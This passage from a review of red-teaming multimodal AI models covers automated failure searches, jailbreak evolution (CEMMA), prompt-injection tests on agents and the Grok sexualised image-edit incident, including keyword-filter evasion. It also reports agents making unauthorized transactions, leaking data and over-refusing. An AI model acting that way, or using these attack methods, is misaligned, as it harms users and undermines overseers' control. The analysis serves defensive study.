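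3. A judge, usually another model, decides whether the answer is a failure.
4. The generator adapts and proposes more cases like the ones that worked.
5. The system keeps the confirmed failures.

For example, the generator might pick a street photograph and produce the question "How many of the bicycles have a rider?" If the target's answer is three and the judge's count is two, the system stores the case, and the generator learns to produce more questions about counting.

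The red-teaming loop only finds failures, so it leaves the target model as unreliable as before. To repair the model, a developer has to write a better answer to each stored case and train the model on those answers. Only this repair step can replace or supplement preference tuning. It can also supply data for preference tuning, because a failed answer and its correction form a preference pair.

### Fixed sets of difficult cases

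*Red Teaming Visual Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first red-team data for multimodal models. The dataset, RTVLM, is a fixed set of 5,200 image–question pairs, built without a feedback loop: 1,800 about faithfulness, 1,000 about safety, 400 about privacy and 2,000 about fairness. People wrote some of the questions, and GPT-4 wrote the rest from human examples. In one faithfulness task, the model is shown the wrong country's flag and asked to name a singer's nationality.

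GPT-4V graded the answers from 0 to 10. LLaVA-RLHF-7B averaged 5.37, below both its SFT-only counterpart (6.02) and LLaVA-1.5-7B (6.39), so preference tuning against hallucination did not improve its scores on these cases.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,600 of the pairs, 400 from each aspect, with answers written by GPT-4V. Training took about half an hour on one GPU. They also tried ShareGPT4V, a set of ordinary image descriptions:

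| Fine-tuning data | RTVLM test (0–10) | MMHal-Bench (0–6) | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 2.30 | 64.3 |
| RTVLM | 6.88 | 2.55 | 66.8 |
| ShareGPT4V | 6.25 | 2.28 | 71.9 |
| Both | 6.81 | 2.59 | 71.2 |

The abstract reports gains of 10% on RTVLM and 13% on MMHal-Bench. The first figure is right, but the second should be 11%. Only the model trained on both the red-team data and ShareGPT4V gained 13% over plain LLaVA-1.5. The red-team data still seems responsible for the improvement, since ShareGPT4V alone did not raise the MMHal-Bench score.

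The gain on RTVLM itself is harder to trust, because GPT-4V both wrote the training answers and graded the results. GPT-4V and human graders agreed well on which half of the scale an answer fell in, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), but their average scores differed. People gave LLaVA-1.5-7B an average of 7.35 before this training and GPT-4V gave it 6.27, a gap larger than the 0.61 points gained from training.

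The test also has just 100 examples. The training set took 400 questions from each aspect, and RTVLM has only 400 privacy questions, so a test that doesn't overlap with the training set cannot include any. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the training improved privacy.

For *MLLMGUARD*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead had nine crowd workers write 2,282 cases in English and Chinese about privacy, bias, toxicity, truthfulness and legality. They took 82% of the images from social media to avoid pictures the models had already seen in training. Three reviewers checked the cases and removed those a model could answer without the image, a flaw that Hu and colleagues later found in several safety benchmarks.

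People also scored the answers of 13 models. MiniGPT-v2, a small open model, gave ideal answers 49.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for GPT-4V, but it did much worse on truthfulness (44.0% against 79.0%). Gu and colleagues used the human scores to train an automatic judge, which they report is more accurate than GPT-4.

Human-written cases are probably cleaner than generated ones, but they are slow to replace. A public set is a poor test of the next model once developers have trained on it, so Gu and colleagues published only 1,500 of their cases. VLGuard, the red-team and safety data from *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), is also a fixed set.

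### Searching for factual errors

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained a generator to find questions that a model answers wrongly about 1,000 everyday photographs. The target stays frozen. Leaving out two scaling factors, the generator's reward for a question is

$$R = \Delta \cdot V \cdot (1 - C) - (1 - V).$$

$V$ is 1 if the question is clear and answerable from the image, and $C$ is 1 if the target answers correctly. $\Delta$ measures how much the question differs from earlier ones. A valid question that the target answers incorrectly scores 0.8 if $\Delta$ is 0.8, but only 0.1 if it repeats a familiar pattern and $\Delta$ is 0.1. A valid question that the target answers correctly scores 0, and an invalid question scores $-1$.

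Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly answered 32.2% of the generator's valid questions before the generator was trained and 47.6% afterward. When the researchers removed the reward for variety, the rate rose to 66.7%, but the generator kept reusing a few successful templates, such as "How many…", and its questions covered 108 skills instead of 126. A high error rate can therefore mean that the generator has found the same weakness many times. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a similar loss of variety in text-only models when attacker and defender train together, and warns that it may leave the defender exposed to unfamiliar attacks.

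The failure rate also depends on the model that generates the questions. Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 29.4% of questions from a 3B generator and 39.0% of those from a 7B generator. A developer who switches to a better generator between two versions of a model could easily conclude that the model has got worse.

As training went on, the questions became longer and more indirect. One late example refers to an object by its "surface sprinkled with granular elements", wording most people would not use. The failures on signs and logos look more relevant to ordinary use. All three Qwen models in the study, from 3B to 8B, got about half of those questions wrong. Jain and colleagues did not measure how often users ask such questions, so the failure rates do not show how often the models would err in practice.

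*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO to train the question generator. The preferred question in each pair is one the target model answered incorrectly, so preference tuning improves the generator and does not change the target. The method also varies the input systematically, for instance by flipping the image or rewording the question, which tests robustness as well as truthfulness. After four rounds, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-32B had fallen from 86.6% to 65.5%. With more rounds, the questions kept getting harder for this target, but their effect on other models levelled off or shrank because the generator had specialised.

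Models tended to answer yes to yes/no questions and miscounted groups of more than five, errors that are easy to imagine in real use. One of the headline numbers is doubtful. The paper reports 65.53% accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and the equivalent error rate, 34.47%, for GPT-4o, but another table puts GPT-4o's accuracy on the trained generator's questions at 83.86%.

### When the judge is wrong

If a developer retrains on the failures, the judge's mistakes become training labels. Jain and colleagues compared the labels from their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with those from crowdworkers. The labels matched 80% of the time on whether a question was valid and 75% of the time on whether the target had failed. The researchers call this strong agreement. It may be good enough for comparing generators, but it is low for training data.

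Suppose a target model gets 45 of 100 questions wrong, and the judge mislabels a quarter of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones. The judge would flag about 48 answers as wrong, of which 34 would be wrong and 14 would be right. Training on that list would teach the model to change 14 correct answers. The judge's true error rate may be lower than a quarter, since crowdworkers make mistakes too.

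Xu and colleagues handle this better by asking GPT-4o for its verdict five times and accepting it only if at least four of the five agree with high confidence. People decide the rest. The accepted verdicts matched human labels 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the uncertain ones, so people review the cases where GPT-4o is least reliable. But the process is not fully automatic, and about one in eight accepted verdicts still disagrees with the human label.

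If the judge in automated red-teaming wrongly flags a harmless reply, it adds a needless refusal to the training data. Over many rounds, these refusals could teach the model to over-refuse, as training on several fixed safety datasets does.

### Searching for social bias

Automated searches for bias are newer. *DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with questions about age, race and gender from the BBQ bias benchmark and pairs them with synthetic pictures of people. Each question is about something the picture cannot show, such as whether the person has trouble learning new technology. The options are "yes", "no" and "cannot determine", and only the last is correct.

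Two copies of Qwen3-32B run the search. DPO trains the first to propose cases that draw a yes or no from the target. The second rewrites each question three times, in light of the target's previous answers. These are the targets' accuracies on questions about age, in percent:

| Target | Starting questions | After training the first copy | After three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 92.2 | 83.1 | 46.0 |
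| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.3 | 80.3 | 40.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 89.6 | 82.0 | 51.3 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B began with the highest score and ended with the lowest, while Gemma did the opposite. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed tests miss deeper bias, which may be true. However, each model faced questions written to exploit its own weaknesses, so the scores in the last column come from different tests.

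Rewriting can also change what a question measures. In one example, the original question is whether the person finds new technology difficult. By the third rewrite, it is whether a volunteer teaching a class would expect this person to need more help than others. A model that answers yes may be predicting the volunteer's prejudice instead of showing its own. In a manual check of 1,500 cases from the finished benchmark, 95.2% passed as valid tests of harmful bias, but the benchmark also includes easier questions from before the rewrites, so the rate for rewritten questions alone may be different.

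DeepBias counts every yes or no answer as biased, even if the model gives the same answer for an old person and a young one. It therefore measures unsupported judgments about people more than unequal treatment of groups. The experiments did not include retraining the target model. A developer who retrained it would need to add questions that can be answered from the picture, or the model could learn to say "cannot determine" whenever a person appears.

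A small model's failures may also be a poor guide to a larger model's. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 88.5% on the questions that reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 40.8%.

### Retraining on the failures

*Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CEMMA, a system that finds attacks and also repairs the target model. CEMMA starts with known jailbreaks and keeps each image fixed while a language model changes the text. The language model can reword a request, borrow the structure of a more successful one, or apply the differences between a successful request and a failed one. A judge scores the target's answers, and the most successful attacks become the starting point for the next round.

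After each round, CEMMA rewrites the harmful answers as refusals and fine-tunes the target on them, mixed with a much larger number of harmless conversations from VLGuard. The next search runs against the updated model. The main experiment used 20 cases at a time over three rounds, so it took little effort compared with collecting tens of thousands of preference pairs.

The researchers compared this with SFT on the original, fixed jailbreaks. The table gives attack success on tests held out from training, in percent:

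| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B: untrained | Fixed data | CEMMA | LLaVA-1.5-7B: untrained | Fixed data | CEMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MML jailbreaks | 62.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Harmful VLGuard requests | 17.9 | 13.2 | 5.1 | 66.7 | 39.5 | 34.2 |

Fixed data produced most of the improvement, and the loop added a little more. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the percentages are consistent with 14 successful attacks out of 67 before training, 6 out of 78 after SFT on fixed data and 2 out of 79 after CEMMA. The difference of four attacks between SFT and CEMMA could easily be due to chance. On VLGuard, the improvement for LLaVA-1.5-7B appears to be two cases out of 38.

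The held-out tests are also closely related to the training material. Two use variants of jailbreaks from the starting set, and the third comes from the dataset that supplied the harmless conversations. Shi and colleagues list another benchmark, HADES, among their held-out tests but give no separate result for it. A new search against the retrained model with a different attacker would be a harder test.

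With CEMMA, Qwen3-VL-8B refused none of the harmless VLGuard requests, of which there seem to have been about 40. With a defensive system prompt added, the refusal rate was 7.5%, compared with 40.0% for the model trained on fixed data. These results are encouraging, but VLGuard is an easy test to pass because the first word of a question often reveals whether it is harmless. MOSSBench would be a more informative test.

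As with factual errors, the choice of attacker strongly affects the results. The starting jailbreaks succeeded against Qwen-VL-Plus 38.6% of the time on SafeBench. After the search, the peak rate against the same unchanged model was 78.6% with GPT-5 writing the variations and 62.7% with Gemini 3 Pro. The judge was Qwen3-Max, which also wrote the attacks in the retraining experiment. It received only the target's answer and a label for the harmful goal, so it could miss answers that are dangerous only in combination with the picture.

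Results from text-only models also support the idea. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that training against an evolving attacker improved safety by 17.33% over training against a static one. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI used a similar method at a much larger scale to make GPT-5.6 resist prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads. But OpenAI's attacker had less training on multimodal inputs and on jailbreaks that violate content policies, the two areas CEMMA covers.

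None of these experiments shows whether the loop is better than preference tuning, because CEMMA trains only on the refusals. CEMMA already has the harmful answer that each refusal replaces, so running DPO on these pairs would be a simple comparison.

### Which failures the searches cover

The four adaptive multimodal systems divide the aspects of trustworthiness between them:

| System | Failures it looks for | What the search varies | Retrains the target? |
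|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Factual and perceptual errors | Questions | No |
| FuzzingRL, by Xu and colleagues | Factual errors, sensitivity to wording and image changes | Questions and images | No |
| DeepBias, by Li and colleagues | Bias about age, race and gender | Questions and images | No |
| CEMMA, by Shi and colleagues | Harmful answers | Text only | Yes |

Only the search for harmful answers leads to retraining, and it targets models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explore attacks through the image. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) does more to address such attacks, with adversarial training and tests on image, text and combined attacks.

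No system in the table searches for privacy failures, though the fixed sets include 400 privacy cases in RTVLM and 323 in MLLMGuard. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) points to a likely reason. Most automated methods use an existing content-safety model as the judge, so they search for the kinds of harm it can recognise. The paper's method trains a generator for arbitrary goals without a ready-made judge, but it was developed for language models.

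Privacy failures are also harder to judge, because the same request can be fine from a document's owner but not from someone else. A generator could produce such cases in pairs, with the same document and request but different users, and count a failure whenever the target model gives both users the same response. A model that refused everything would then fail, and the stored failures would include needless refusals as well as leaks.

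## Evidence from deployed systems

Most red-teaming experiments attack a model by itself, but people use products in which developers have added instructions, filters and access limits. Evidence about these products comes from incident investigations and from system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that developers publish when they release a model. Both sources can reveal failures that researchers did not think to test for, but they rarely show how much one training method contributed, because several safeguards act at once.

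### The first image and voice products

OpenAI trained GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, with RLHF and then added safeguards for images. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the finished model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people in photographs. To teach GPT-4V to refuse harmful requests that include images, OpenAI took text examples, had GPT-4 pick the two most harmful phrases in each, and replaced those phrases with images from the web.

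Early versions of GPT-4V often produced stereotypes when testers made them choose between options and explain the choice. OpenAI trained the launch version to refuse questions about people that a picture cannot answer, such as what job a woman has. *GPT-4V Safety Study Uncovers Visual Jailbreaks and Privacy Dangers*, a summary by the AI company Galileo, reports that the model refused 100% of such questions after this training. GPT-4V also refused 100% of harmful requests shown as screenshots, but only in combination with a separate refusal system, so that result can't be attributed to training.

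The card also describes one of the first large trials with real users, in which the organisation Be My Eyes used GPT-4V to describe photographs for blind and low-vision people. By September 2023, its 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. One tester said the model had "very confidently" named an item that was not on a menu. A blind user has little chance of catching this kind of failure in image understanding. Testers noticed fewer and milder errors as the trial went on, though OpenAI gives no rate. Be My Eyes still warned users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street.

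Many testers also wanted to know what the people around them looked like, which a sighted person learns at a glance. A model that declines all questions about faces protects the people in the photographs but denies these users that information. OpenAI planned to let the tool describe faces without naming anyone.

GPT-4o can listen and speak, so the equivalent risks involve voices. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes training the model to refuse to identify a speaker by voice, while still naming the source of a famous quotation. The model should also refuse to judge how intelligent a speaker is, but may say that someone sounds British. It could also speak in an unapproved voice, so OpenAI trained it on approved voices and added a classifier that checks whether the output deviates from them.

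Outside tests found gaps in the refusals. *The Model Hears You* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mostly agreed to identify speakers when the researchers supplied their own system prompts. In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025), the model tended to refuse one version of a test of whether two clips had the same speaker but answered another. Safety training on images has a similar weakness, since rewording a question can change whether a model refuses.

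### Recent tests with images

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a test of forbidden requests that combine text and images. Astra generally gave safe responses more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did slightly worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. Every request in this test is forbidden, so it cannot measure over-refusal. OpenAI measures that separately and found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones.

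OpenAI runs these tests without the product's outer safeguards, so they are better evidence about the model than about what users see. Its main safety benchmark comes from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. That makes the benchmark hard, as OpenAI intends, but it can also overstate how much a new model has improved. If two models are equally good but fail on different requests, the second will score higher on a test made from the first one's failures.

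The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports automated safety scores only as changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro. The score fell by 0.33 percentage points for questions about images and rose by 0.10 for text. Google describes the text change as "non-egregious", which suggests that a higher score means more violations and that the image result is therefore a small improvement. Without the absolute scores, readers can't tell whether violations are rare or common.

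### Instructions hidden in what an agent sees

An agent that operates a computer can encounter prompt injections in web pages, emails and screenshots. Developers publish results from outside testers for few safety properties, but resistance to these indirect attacks is one of them. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks on Astra in coding, tool use and computer use. With 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

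In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, a more reassuring result than Gray Swan's. Part of the difference may come from different ways of counting. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed at least once about 3% of the time. The attacks also differ, and OpenAI trained Astra against its own automated attacker. Gray Swan's result is therefore the better guide to unfamiliar attacks, although its overall figure combines instructions the agent sees on screen with those it reads as text.

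Results on familiar attacks can be nearly useless for predicting how a model will handle new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* system card reports near-perfect scores on two prompt-injection tests, but warns that both came from the same data as the training examples. OpenAI has since dropped its older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. Half of the prompts in Astra's jailbreak tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training.

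Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external injection benchmark. The model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and it still helped with harmless security tasks.

### Separating the safeguards

Developers list many safeguards but usually report only their combined effect. For Astra, OpenAI lists training to reason about its policies, adversarial training against an automated attacker, classifiers, monitoring of agents' actions, and stricter limits for users it considers high-risk. It also changed the pre-training data and the grading during reinforcement learning. Any of these changes to the model could explain the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI doesn't report the effect of preference tuning separately.

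One safeguard does have its own before-and-after result. OpenAI gives agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user for approval. It tested the models with and without this policy on computer and browser tasks designed to invite mistakes. The table gives the share of tasks with each bad outcome, in percent:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
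|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Leaked data | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate by 10.8 points but Astra's by only 0.4. Without the policy, switching from Sol to Astra cut the rate by 15.4 points. The 10.8-point and 15.4-point reductions add up to more than Sol's initial rate of 18.8%, so the two effects must overlap. How much a safeguard contributes therefore depends on what is already in place, and the large gains from preference tuning in small open models may shrink in a product that has other defences.

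According to Anthropic's system cards, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. Anthropic largely dealt with child safety weaknesses in an earlier model, Mythos 5, by changing the claude.ai system prompt, and planned to address them through training in later releases. Other companies that build on these models through the API would not automatically get the protection of the claude.ai system prompt.

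According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's two releases are the same model, except that Fable has added classifiers. Sending both the same harmful and harmless images would therefore give a cleaner test of what the classifiers block correctly and what they block by mistake.

### Sexualised image edits with Grok

Producing images carries a different risk from understanding them. A model can interpret a photograph correctly, follow the request accurately and still seriously harm the person in the photograph. This happened on a large scale with Grok, the chatbot that xAI developed and built into the social network X.

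The most detailed account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report under Canada's privacy law. In July 2025, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, an image model that was better at preserving a person's face in an edited picture. On 23–24 December, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. Users could also ask the @Grok account for an edit in a public thread, where the result would appear. Within days, people were using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children.

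Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok generated vary in method and certainty. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about three million between 29 December and 8 January, including some 23,000 of children. The research group AI Forensics examined more than 20,000 Grok images made between 25 December and 1 January and found that over half showed people in minimal clothing. Computer Weekly reported that 81% of those images showed people who presented as women. The Canadian regulator took no position on the total, but the companies did not deny that such images existed.

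xAI already had filters. Classifiers checked requests and outputs for keywords such as "child", and the system compared images with lists of known abuse material. Users avoided the keywords with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". Lists of known images are also poorly suited to catching a picture that Grok has just created.

The risk assessments had missed how people would use the product. X's privacy assessment covered an older image model and did not include Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI had considered sexual exploitation but rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. It also did not assess the public @Grok account separately.

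Tests of the chat model did not fill this gap, because a different model, Grok Imagine, produced the images. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published three months before the incident, reports that xAI tested whether the chat model would help with serious crimes, including creating child sexual abuse material, and judged the overall risk of malicious use to be low. A chat model's refusals protect people only if a harmful request has to pass through that model and the model detects the harm.

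OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes checks at several points. The system can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator. A separate multimodal model then reasons about the policy and the user's intent, checks all the text and images going in, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. The last check can catch a harmful picture even if the request's wording looked innocent, but the description does not establish how often it succeeds.

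### What changed after the incident

X and xAI began their emergency response on 28 December. On 8 January, xAI blocked requests for sexualised pictures of identifiable people through @Grok and restricted image generation there to paying subscribers. It told the Canadian regulator that on 14 January it extended the block to Grok's other versions. But the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that users in Britain, France and Belgium could still make pictures of real people in swimwear the next morning.

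By 13–14 January, AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in close to 10% of the images it sampled, down from over half. The controls probably contributed to this drop, but the block and the paywall began on the same day, amid heavy publicity, so their effects can't be separated. X reported that violations had fallen by about half but did not give the original number, so it is unclear how many sexualised images Grok was still making. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

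xAI later improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing, and further restricted image generation for people who don't pay. Most of the changes it described were filters and access limits, so the incident offers little evidence for or against preference tuning.

In June 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that both companies had broken privacy law by using people's images without valid consent and for an inappropriate purpose. It recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that the safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with the findings and refused to suspend it. The regulator has no power to order changes, but the companies agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits of how well the safeguards work (*Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026).

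Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation into X on 12 January. By October, it had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law. Ofcom could not investigate images made in the standalone Grok app because of gaps in the law's coverage of chatbots. But it got the company to block revealing pictures of real people in the app, and later to stop users with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with the app's image generator.

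The European Commission is also investigating. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X's three annual risk reports to the EU never mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as low risk. Virginia and Oregon sued in November (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States Over Grok AI*). They allege that the safety testing was inadequate and that reported cases of Grok-generated abuse material increased between December 2025 and June 2026, after most of the new controls had begun. The company, now part of SpaceX, says it has strengthened its classifiers and continually tests its protections.
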